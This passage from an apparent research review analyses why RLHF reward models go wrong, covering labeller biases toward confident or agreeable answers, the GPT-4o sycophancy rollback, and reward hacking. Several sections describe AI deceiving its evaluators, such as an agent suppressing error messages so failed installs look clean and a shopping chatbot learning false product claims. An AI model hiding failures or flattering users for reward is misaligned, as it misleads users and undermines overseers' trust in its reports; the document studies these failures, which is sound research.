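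*Rater State Bias* proposes that labellers under sustained strain, for instance from judging distressing material, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. If labellers make a share f of their judgements under such strain, and it raises their chance of choosing the validating response by d, the overall share of judgements that favour that response rises by f · d. For example, if strain affects a fifth of the judgements and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, which moves the score gap by 0.12. With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.1), even this small shift more than triples the odds of the validating response.

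Labellers' states that vary randomly around a neutral average act as noise, and more labels reduce their effect. A state that pushes judgements in one direction throughout the labelling acts as bias, even though it is temporary for each person. Whether labellers are independent doesn't affect the average shift, but shared working conditions reduce how much information the labels contain. If 1,000 labellers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, their judgements are worth about as much as those of 48 independent people.

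No data yet confirm this hypothesis. The evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, not from preference labelling. The paper proposes a pilot audit using 200 prompts, half of them about grief, abuse or loneliness. The audit would compare how quickly and strongly responses from three training stages of one open model validate the user. A positive result would show a pattern in the model's outputs, but the paper acknowledges that tracing the pattern to the labellers' state would require records of individual labellers or a controlled experiment.

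### Confident answers and the errors people miss

The evidence about tone is more direct. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction made some responses authoritative and persuasive, and others cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked several types of error in each response. The researchers also acted as experts and checked 300 examples for each type of error.

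The next table gives the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out responses that refused the request.

| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately unassertive | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Deliberately assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers marked about eleven assertive responses as wrong for every one that crowdworkers marked. For unassertive responses, the ratio was less than two to one. Crowdworkers also missed more contradictions between the response and the user's request when the response was assertive.

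The hidden instructions changed the content of responses as well as their tone. Unassertive responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which probably explains why they contained fewer errors. The experts' figures are therefore needed to tell whether crowdworkers marked fewer errors in assertive responses because those responses were better.

The expert figures, however, come from small samples. If the 300 examples were spread evenly over the five styles in the experiment (two others varied how complex the language was), each percentage is based on about 60 responses, and fewer once refusals are excluded. The 24.6% would then represent about 14 responses and the 12.5% about six, too few to establish that assertive responses contained more errors. The main finding is somewhat better supported. Crowdworkers fell short of the experts by 22 points on assertive responses and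 by 5 on unassertive ones. The 17-point difference between these gaps has a standard error of roughly 8, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it but can't be ruled out.

The experts had also proposed the hypothesis and could see the tone of each response, so they may have searched harder for mistakes in the assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, and treat them as an estimate of the true error rates.

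The study also collected overall quality scores from a separate group, and these are closer to preference labels than error marks are. Responses rated as more assertive received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't settle the direction of the effect, since good responses may sound more assertive. In a related experiment, the researchers estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusals lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Labellers who give accuracy too little weight can mislead a reward model even if tone doesn't influence them.

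Later evidence suggests that "confident tone" describes the feature imprecisely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, cites tests in which reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave hedged ones negative scores. The paper interprets this as a sign that human preference data penalises uncertainty. If so, δ marks the absence of hedging more than the presence of emphasis. The paper also cites a 2025 test that found a bias towards high certainty in two models, one of them a reward model. But reward model scores are only indirect evidence about labels, and a penalty for hedging is an error only where the doubt was justified.

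### Agreement with the user

Labellers may also favour responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked in preference data for the origin of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF in terms of 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labellers' choices from these features.

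The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised a response's chances. Labellers in this dataset therefore rewarded both agreement and truth, and which they favoured when the two conflicted depended on the case.

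The regression did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made this distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by using a language model to grade how far each response validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The grader matched human judgements on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values, with labellers from five countries.

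For each dataset, they computed the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable than its rival and subtracted the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The table gives these differences in percentage points.

| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
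| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement occurs where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that labellers generally like flattery. But the datasets differ greatly in the bottom row, where Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment labellers slightly disfavoured it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute such contrasts to differences in the labellers, the examples they see and the task they are given. In the bias model, θ therefore depends on the dataset and the type of prompt, so a developer can't take its value from someone else's data.

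These differences are not estimates of θ either, because they compare responses without adjusting for other qualities, and the agreeable responses may also have been clearer or more helpful. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for other qualities but did not separate valid claims from invalid ones, and an estimate of the bias would require both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels can correctly favour agreement, but a reward model trained on them may learn to favour agreement in general. If the model then favours agreement with false claims, that is a recovery error, because the labels were correct.

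*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges. The models preferred agreeable responses about as much as the humans did, but their preference for jargon and vague statements was much stronger than the humans'. Human bias alone therefore does not explain the models' preference for jargon, though it could explain their preference for agreement. The comparison is imperfect because the people who judged these responses may differ from those who labelled the training data.

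### When does a labeller bias tilt the reward?

Labellers who like agreement also like accuracy, so their bias does not always reach the reward model as a preference for agreeing. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. They consider prompts in which the user has a false belief, and call a comparison between an agreeing response y₁ and a correcting response y₀ a mixed pair. For each such prompt they define a bias statistic,

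B(x) = average of log[ P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁) ],

where the average runs over mixed pairs written by the starting model. They also define a reward gap, the average learned score of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Their theorem says that, with unlimited labels and labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is positive exactly when B is positive. The reason is simple. Under that formula, the log-odds for each mixed pair equal the difference between the two scores, so averaging them gives the reward gap itself.

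With δ = 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, B equals θ minus the average amount by which correcting responses exceed agreeing ones in target reward. B is therefore positive when labellers' liking for agreement outweighs everything that makes the correction better. If B is negative, labellers may still be biased toward agreement, but the correction's advantage on that prompt is larger than the bias.

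B also differs from the rate at which agreeing responses win, and it can be negative even when they win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.1 because the absurd response's heavy losses outweigh the others' narrow wins. A developer who counted wins would get the direction of the reward gap wrong.

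If the Bradley–Terry formula fits imperfectly, a weaker guarantee applies. Let ε be the average error in the predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between m and 1 − m. The reward gap is then at least

B − ε / (m(1 − m)).

With m = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, a positive reward gap is certain only if B exceeds about 0.22.

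A positive reward gap makes the policy agree more often under light optimisation. Stronger optimisation gives the highest scores more weight than the averages, which can shift the policy the other way. For example, if every agreeing response scores 1, while 5% of correcting responses score 5 and the rest score 0, agreeing responses have the higher average. With a heavy KL penalty, such as β = 10, the policy shifts towards agreement, but with β = 1 it shifts towards the corrections that score 5. The size of the shift also depends on the starting model, since a model that almost always corrects the user has few agreeing responses for optimisation to amplify.

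Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are using trivia and other factual prompts in which the user either adds a wrong guess or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. They scored the responses with open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and this proportion was similar for small and large reward models.

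To test whether these gaps predict behaviour, they divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n selection on responses from a different language model. As n grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on some questions and reduce it on others. This fits an earlier result: Sharma and colleagues optimised against the reward model used to train Claude 2 and saw some forms of sycophancy increase while others decreased.

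The experiment supports the link from reward gap to behaviour better than the link from labels to reward gap, because the researchers did not calculate B from any labeller's choices. A small reward model may fail to recognise that a trivia answer is wrong and score it highly for its fluency, which would be a recovery error, not a copied bias. The instruction to support the user may also have produced a warmer or more assertive style, and Shapira and colleagues note that they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also odd. In one of the three they picked at random to illustrate the scores, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

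Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own questions, because labellers who share the user's misconception will favour the answer that confirms it. The high figure for invalid moral claims on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, is consistent with this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test it.

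### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Three days later OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the GPT‑4o update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The account adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable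 responses".

Before release, the standard evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The company's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, so what users approved of differed from what the developers intended. This mismatch appeared in everyday conversation, where a service with 500 million weekly users has plenty of ratings, as we would expect from systematic label error.

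The account does not establish that the ratings caused the change, because it contains no ratings data and no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases. Even if the new signal was responsible, a model trained on the ratings might have exaggerated a mild preference among users. A user's thumbs-up for a single answer is also a different kind of judgement from a paid labeller's choice between two, so the episode is weak evidence about ordinary preference datasets.

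Bhattacharjee and colleagues isolated the effect of a biased standard in a controlled experiment, though on a much smaller scale and with an AI judge in place of users. From a catalogue of about 3,600 values, they selected 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that emphasised it and one that suppressed it, then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model against the resulting grades. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than those trained with the suppressed values. When the values were drawn at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. A biased standard alone can therefore make a model more sycophantic,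 but in this test the effect was modest even for values chosen to produce it.

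## One symptom, two possible causes

In the invented example below, missing labels and biased labels each lead to exactly the same reward model, which scores a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

### Two worlds, one reward model

Every answer is either correct or wrong and either confident or hedged, and its score is

r = a · (1 if correct) + b · (1 if confident).

The developers care only about correctness. By their standard a = 2.20 and b = 0, so someone who could check the answers would choose a correct one over a wrong one 90% of the time, regardless of tone.

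In world A, every labelled pair compares a confident correct answer with a hedged wrong one, and labellers choose the correct answer 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this share into a score gap of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so the data determine only the sum a + b = 2.20. All the reward models in this table fit the labels equally well, but they score the conflicting pair, a confident wrong answer and a hedged correct one, differently.

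| a | b | Predicted share choosing the correct answer in the labelled pair | Predicted share choosing the wrong answer in the conflicting pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.10 | 1.10 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.79 | 1.41 | 90% | 65% |
| 0 | 2.20 | 90% | 90% |

The training procedure determines which of them the model learns. If the final layer takes two fixed signals, one for correctness and one for confidence, and its weights start at zero, gradient descent splits the reward evenly between equally strong signals. But a network can probably detect a hedge more easily than a pharmacological mistake, so the confidence signal may be stronger. If it is a third stronger, each training step moves its weight a third further, and that weight then multiplies a signal that is itself a third stronger. This makes b 16/9 times as large as a, giving a = 0.79 and b = 1.41. If the confidence signal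 is three times as strong, b is nine times as large as a, and the model predicts that 85% of labellers will choose the confident wrong answer.

In world B, developers have also collected 1,000 labels on the conflicting pair, and labellers choose the confident wrong answer 65% of the time. This is plausible for labellers who overlook errors in assertive text, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to do. The 65% rate gives b − a = log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, with a 95% interval of about ±0.13. Combined with a + b = 2.20, this gives b = 1.41 and a = 0.79. With 100,000 labels, the interval would shrink to ±0.013 around the same wrong value.

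Reward models from worlds A and B can thus have the same weights and score each answer identically, so nobody could tell them apart by inspecting them. In both worlds, the model scores the confident wrong answer 2.82 points too high relative to the hedged correct one. This is all recovery error in world A, if the labellers there would have judged the conflicting pair correctly, and all systematic label error in world B.

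We can't tell from the labels in world A how the labellers would judge the conflicting pair. The 90% could come from labellers who check every fact and ignore tone, or from labellers who check nothing and prefer confident answers. Suppose the developers collect 100 ordinary and 100 expert labels on the conflicting pair. The table shows how many labellers of each kind we should expect to choose the wrong answer.

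| Case | Predicted by the reward model | Ordinary labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A, unbiased labellers | 65 | 10 | 10 |
| World B | 65 | 65 | 10 |
| World A, biased labellers, all reward on confidence | 90 | 65 | 10 |

In world A, with unbiased labellers, the ordinary labels contradict the reward model and are almost enough to correct it, so the expert labels add little. Ten choices out of 100 put b − a at −2.20 ± 0.65, so b must lie between about −0.33 and 0.33. In world B, the ordinary labels agree with the reward model, and only the expert labels reveal its mistake. The difference between 65 and 10 is about ten standard errors, so even 20 labels of each kind would usually be enough to detect it.

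The last row contains both errors. The reward model is 1.58 points away from its labellers, who are 2.82 points away from the target. A developer who bought only ordinary labels would see the predicted share fall from 90% to 65% and might conclude that the problem was mostly solved.

Real reward models show the same symptom. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on questions about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, comparing plain answers with the same answers after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The experiment examined the finished reward models and not the labels they were trained on, so it cannot show whether missing coverage or systematic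 label error caused the symptom.

Fein and colleagues also use a more demanding standard than the example does, under which hedging should never raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of a wrong one. The sum a + b can meet this standard only if b is zero, because it gives confidence the same value whether or not the answer is correct. A third term, for answers that are both correct and confident, would fix this, but developers would then need at least three kinds of comparison to link the four types of answer, and world A supplies only one.

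A policy can also misbehave for reasons unrelated to the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on warmer conversations, without any preference optimisation, made five language models affirm users' false beliefs about 40% more. A developer who finds a sycophantic policy should therefore check whether the reward model favours sycophantic answers before asking why.

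### Correct labels and a feature that tracks quality

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case of world A in robotics. The researchers simulated robots that reached for a target, fed a person with a spoon, or scratched an itch. A program compared sequences of movements by their true reward, so the labels had no systematic error. For each task, the researchers fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons and trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

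| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy, so the optimiser had worked correctly. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because high speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. When the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, the robot did far better.

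The feeding robot's reward model made a subtler mistake. The spoon had nearly always approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a low signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the model gave its highest scores to a spoon behind the person's head.

This is recovery error, but whether it counts as missing coverage depends on how we describe the inputs. If we describe them by the spoon's position, the data contained almost no examples of a spoon behind the head, which is a near-violation of overlap. But if we describe them by the spoon's distance from the mouth, a spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth is the same input as one 10 centimetres in front, and the data contained plenty of those. Latent overlap then holds for distance, and the reward model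 fails because it learned a different feature. Overlap in the features that determine the reward helps only if the model has learned those features.

The scratching task points to another kind of recovery error. Adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a good policy. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. The network apparently could not learn this feature from the raw measurements, although they contained the necessary information.

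Random variation in the labels also did more harm than we might expect from noise that cancels out. When the simulated labellers chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula instead of always picking the better sequence, the reward model's test accuracy was at least as high, but the resulting policy was far worse. This is probably because noise makes it harder to distinguish a real cause of reward from a feature that nearly always accompanies it. These were small networks on toy tasks, so we can't infer much about chatbots from the failure rates, but the mechanism isn't specific to robots.

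### A reward model that leans on a feature more than people do

The same problem is messier in language models, where the labellers have leanings of their own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. To isolate jargon, for example, the researchers had a language model rewrite an answer to add jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. The two versions were therefore both machine rewrites and differed mainly in jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

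That figure alone does not show that reward models exaggerate, because a reward model always prefers the response with the higher score, however small the gap, whereas people split. Suppose 54.4% of people prefer the version with jargon when everything else is equal. A reward model that reproduces this preference perfectly gives jargon an advantage of 0.18 points and therefore prefers it in every pair. A majority of three people prefers it in only about 57% of pairs. The model therefore disagrees with the majority in about 43% of pairs, even though its recovery error is zero.

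The correlations are better evidence because they differ in sign, and split opinions can weaken a correlation but can't reverse its sign. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

To find the cause of the gap, the researchers then examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 65.5% for list formatting. In ordinary data, however, jargon comes with other qualities, perhaps including expertise, and people liked it less once rewriting had isolated it. This resembles world A, with jargon in place of confidence, and suggests that the models' overly high scores for jargon are a recovery error.

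People liked lists, by contrast, even more in isolation, and the models' choices differed from the majority's in only about 13% of those pairs. If developers think that chatbots use too many lists, they are disagreeing with the labellers, and the reward model has learned a systematic label error. Vagueness fits neither explanation well. Its correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, yet the models' scores favoured vague answers much more than people's choices did.

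Jargon counts as a case of missing coverage only if the inputs are described as pairs. Answers with and without jargon are both common, but pairs of answers that differ in little else are rare. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the preferred answer had no jargon and the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain it, and did the same for the other features. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but rose by 4 to 5 points for lists and agreement, which the models had not favoured more than people did. The new pairs clearly affect the scores, but this does not prove that their absence caused the original preference, since enough labels against any feature will make a reward model score it lower.

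Measurements taken after optimisation are even harder to interpret. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer responses in the labels. Optimisation would cause some of this amplification even if the reward model matched the labellers' preferences perfectly.

### Facts that the labeller cannot see or check

Labellers may judge many examples and still never see the fact that matters. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that installs software while a labeller reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that suppresses error messages. When the log does not mention an installation, the labeller has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. The paper assumes that labellers score a log by averaging the values of all the sequences of events that might have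 produced it, weighted by how likely they think each sequence is.

Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −3. A labeller who thinks that 20% of silent logs conceal a failure values a silent log at −0.6, which is 1.4 points better than a visible failure, and so chooses the silent log 80% of the time. If the log does conceal a failure, it is actually 1 point worse than a visible failure, so the systematic label error is 2.4 points.

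With unlimited labels of this kind, the reward model learns how good a run looks. Lang and colleagues consider a policy that is optimal by these labels but not by the true reward. They prove that, if each run always produces the same log, this policy differs in at least one of two ways from a truly optimal policy that the labels undervalue. It may look better while leading labellers to overestimate it more, or it may give up real value so that labellers underestimate it less. An agent does the second when it fills the log with details nobody wants to show that an installation worked.

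Hidden failures meet the definition of coverage because they occur in the labelled data. But no labeller knew they were judging one, so if we describe the inputs by the facts that labellers weighed, hidden failures look like missing coverage. The formal analysis partly supports this reading. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed errors, so even someone who knows the labellers' beliefs exactly can learn only an average of the two values from the labels. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) characterises belief models under which this ambiguity disappears, but it assumes that everything about the labeller's feedback is known except the values themselves. "Label error" is the more useful name when choosing a remedy, because more examples of hidden failures with ordinary labels would not help.

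The error can also grow while the text stays the same. Suppose 20% of silent logs concealed a failure when the labellers judged them, so that their guess was right on average. During optimisation, the agent then learns to hide its failures, and the share of silent logs that conceal one rises to 90%. The same silent log is now worth −2.7 on average, but the reward model still scores it −0.6.

AI judges have this limitation too. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built 300 faulty runs of a customer-support agent by altering correct ones. In 200 of them, the final reply stayed the same even though the agent had made an error, such as paying a refund without the required eligibility check. A language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the original correct runs just as often. If such a judge had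 to compare one of these faulty runs with its original, it would have no basis for a preference, so the label-implied gap would be zero where the target gap is not.

When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But seeing the text is not always enough. In other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. Even when told to check each step, the model flagged one of these promises every time but the other three only once in 42 runs.

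Sometimes raters can't know the relevant fact until later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings from a simulated customer who could not see the product specifications. When the customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training, but the real benefit of the purchases fell below zero, meaning the customer would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims, for example that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the customer saw whether the purchase met the requirement before rating, training raised both satisfaction and benefit. The customer's standard was therefore acceptable, and only the information needed to apply it had been missing.

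When the reward model lacks information that the labeller has, the resulting error is recovery error rather than label error. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward model's input but still generated labels from the true reward. The resulting policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, against 97% when the input included the food. Better labellers would not have reduced this error, because the labels were already correct.

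### Labels from people who ask different questions

What people know affects the questions they ask as well as the answers they prefer, as with the jargon-loving medical experts of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. Let experts prefer the jargon-filled answer 80% of the time and novices 30%, whatever the question. Half of the labellers are experts, but they write 90% of the niche prompts, and people judge only the answers to their own prompts. The recorded share preferring jargon on niche prompts is then

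0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.

A novice who asks a niche question will therefore get an answer full of jargon, although nobody has labelled anything wrongly. How to classify this failure depends on whose preferences the developers want to satisfy. If all the labellers had judged the niche prompts, 55% would have preferred jargon, so the reward model has a recovery error of 0.90 points. Collecting more labels in the same way will not remove this error, because experts will still write most of the niche prompts. If the developers want to satisfy the person asking, a novice's preference differs from the average labeller's by a further 1.05 points, which is systematic label error.

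That description treats the prompt and the answers as the whole input. If the input also includes who is asking, the labels for novices match the target for novices, and the difficulty is that novices rarely ask niche questions. The problem becomes a near-violation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly restate overlap within each group of users c:

0 < P(features of prompt and answers | group c) < 1.

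The condition helps only if the reward model knows the group, and chat products often do not record it.

Real users differ less sharply than those in the example. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tested whether people's identities predict the topics they raise with chatbots. After adjustment for the type of conversation, 11% of the estimated effects were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance, but people from different backgrounds still discussed many of the same subjects. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 583,043 prompts from a chat application run by the data company Scale. It classed 61% of medical professionals' prompts about medicine as highly difficult. Yet healthcare professionals wrote only 24% of the prompts about treating severe psychiatric disorders, one of their most characteristic topics, and 11% of all health prompts.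 Novices' labels are therefore not scarce at this level of detail, though they may be for narrower questions.

Gu and colleagues also found that people's professions affect which model's answer they prefer, even after adjusting for topic, and that this is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect is small. If the test used all 108,176 prompts with side-by-side comparisons, adding profession raised the average log-probability of the recorded choices by only about 0.0014, and the 209 extra parameters would produce about two thirds of that increase by chance. The test didn't adjust for difficulty, so experts may choose differently because they want different things from an answer, or because they ask harder questions, on which the models differ more.

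Rankings of models are ambiguous in the same way. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* reports nearly equal ratings on general prompts for Claude Opus 4.5 (1460) and Grok 4.1 (1465). On difficult prompts from expert users, Claude scored 1545 and Grok 1440, which implies that Claude would win about 65% of such comparisons. Both the people and the prompts differed between the two rankings, so developers would have to give experts and novices the same prompts to separate the two effects.

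## What the labels can reveal and what needs an outside check

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer would rather find systematic label error by looking for patterns in ordinary labels. These patterns can reveal only the part of a bias that differs between labellers. A labeller who nearly always picks the confident answer stands out from the others, but a preference for confident answers that all the labellers share does not show up this way.

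### The same votes fit different levels of bias

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove this in *BA-DPO* as part of a method for training language models on biased preferences. They use the same bias term as before, θ · δ, but give each labeller k a separate bias θ_k. Here δ marks a declared feature, which the developer names in advance and can determine from each response.

In an invented example, two labellers compare confident responses with hedged ones. Tone aside, the confident response is always 1 point worse. Over many pairs, labeller 1 chooses the confident response 62% of the time and labeller 2 38%. Each row of the table fits these votes exactly.

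| Reward that confidence deserves | Bias of labeller 1 | Bias of labeller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Labeller 1's bias is 1 point higher than labeller 2's in every row. But both overvalue confidence in the top row, labeller 2 is unbiased in the middle row, and they err in opposite directions in the bottom row. We cannot determine which row is right by collecting more votes from these two people.

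The theorem generalises this. If a reward r and biases θ_k fit the votes as well as possible, then so do r + a·δ and θ_k − a, for any number a. The votes therefore determine the difference between any two labellers' biases but not the average bias. When two labellers judge the same pair, the reward gap is the same for both, so subtracting one labeller's log-odds from the other's leaves only the difference in their biases. Labellers who never judged the same pair can be linked through others who did.

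The choice of a strongly affects the policy. Moving from the top row to the bottom row raises the reward for confidence by 1 point. When β = 0.5, that makes the odds of a confident response about seven times as high, although the predicted votes stay the same.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on 60 simulated labellers who favoured responses signed with certain names. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 for woman-coded names and 0.98 for black-coded names. This supports the claim about differences, at least for labellers who follow the formula. The correlations don't test whether the estimated average is right, because adding the same number to every estimate would leave them unchanged.

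The average bias toward longer responses was hard to estimate from the 227 real labellers. They preferred longer responses to shorter ones with log-odds of 0.99, which would be the average bias if all of that preference was bias. The method's estimate settled near 0.8 when it trained a small language model and near 0.7 with a larger one. Longer answers are sometimes better, so the true figure could be even lower.

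The theorem has several premises, and relaxing most of them makes matters worse:

- Labellers must be connected through mixed pairs, in which only one response has the feature. If doctors judge only medical prompts and novices judge only the rest, each group has its own unknown constant, and we can't even compare the two groups' biases.
- A labeller's bias must be the same on every pair. Someone who relies on tone only when they can't check the facts breaks this premise, and a bias that can vary freely leaves more undetermined, not less.
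- The developer must declare the feature. A bias towards an undeclared feature can simply end up in the reward.

Developers can sometimes reject the remaining premise, that the feature might deserve some reward. If they decide that the name in a signature should never affect the score, this fixes a, and the votes then reveal each labeller's full bias without an expert. Confidence and length are harder to rule out because they deserve credit in some answers. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice normative, meaning that it depends on what the developers want and not on the labels.

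In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what an agent wants from how it errs in pursuing it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, and they conclude that normative assumptions are necessary.

### Disagreement shows only the errors that judges do not share

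Developers often use several reward models or language models as judges, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors this can detect. In the simplest version of their model, judge j gives a response the score

q + c + u_j,

where q is its target quality, c is an error that all judges share, and u_j is judge j's own error. Both errors vary from one response to another and average zero. If they are all independent, and every judge's own error has the same variance, then for J judges

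Var(mean error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

E[disagreement] = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the disagreement. The next table applies the formulas to three panels of five judges.

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
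|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 |

The top two panels have the same amount of internal disagreement, but one has six times the error variance of the other. The bottom panel has the least disagreement but five times the error variance of the top panel, so a developer who chose it for its agreement would choose badly.

The main conclusion holds even without the independence assumptions that the formulas need. We can add any quantity h that varies between responses and averages zero to the quality of each response, and subtract it from every judge's error. All the scores stay the same, so we cannot distinguish the two cases using any statistic computed from them. Ferrara and colleagues' result has the same structure, with h proportional to the declared feature. Adding more judges does not help, because h can be subtracted from their errors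 too.

Disagreement can also be misleadingly high. If one judge scores every answer to a prompt more harshly than the others do, disagreement rises, but the same answer still wins. The judges' scores must also be on a common scale for the comparison to be meaningful.

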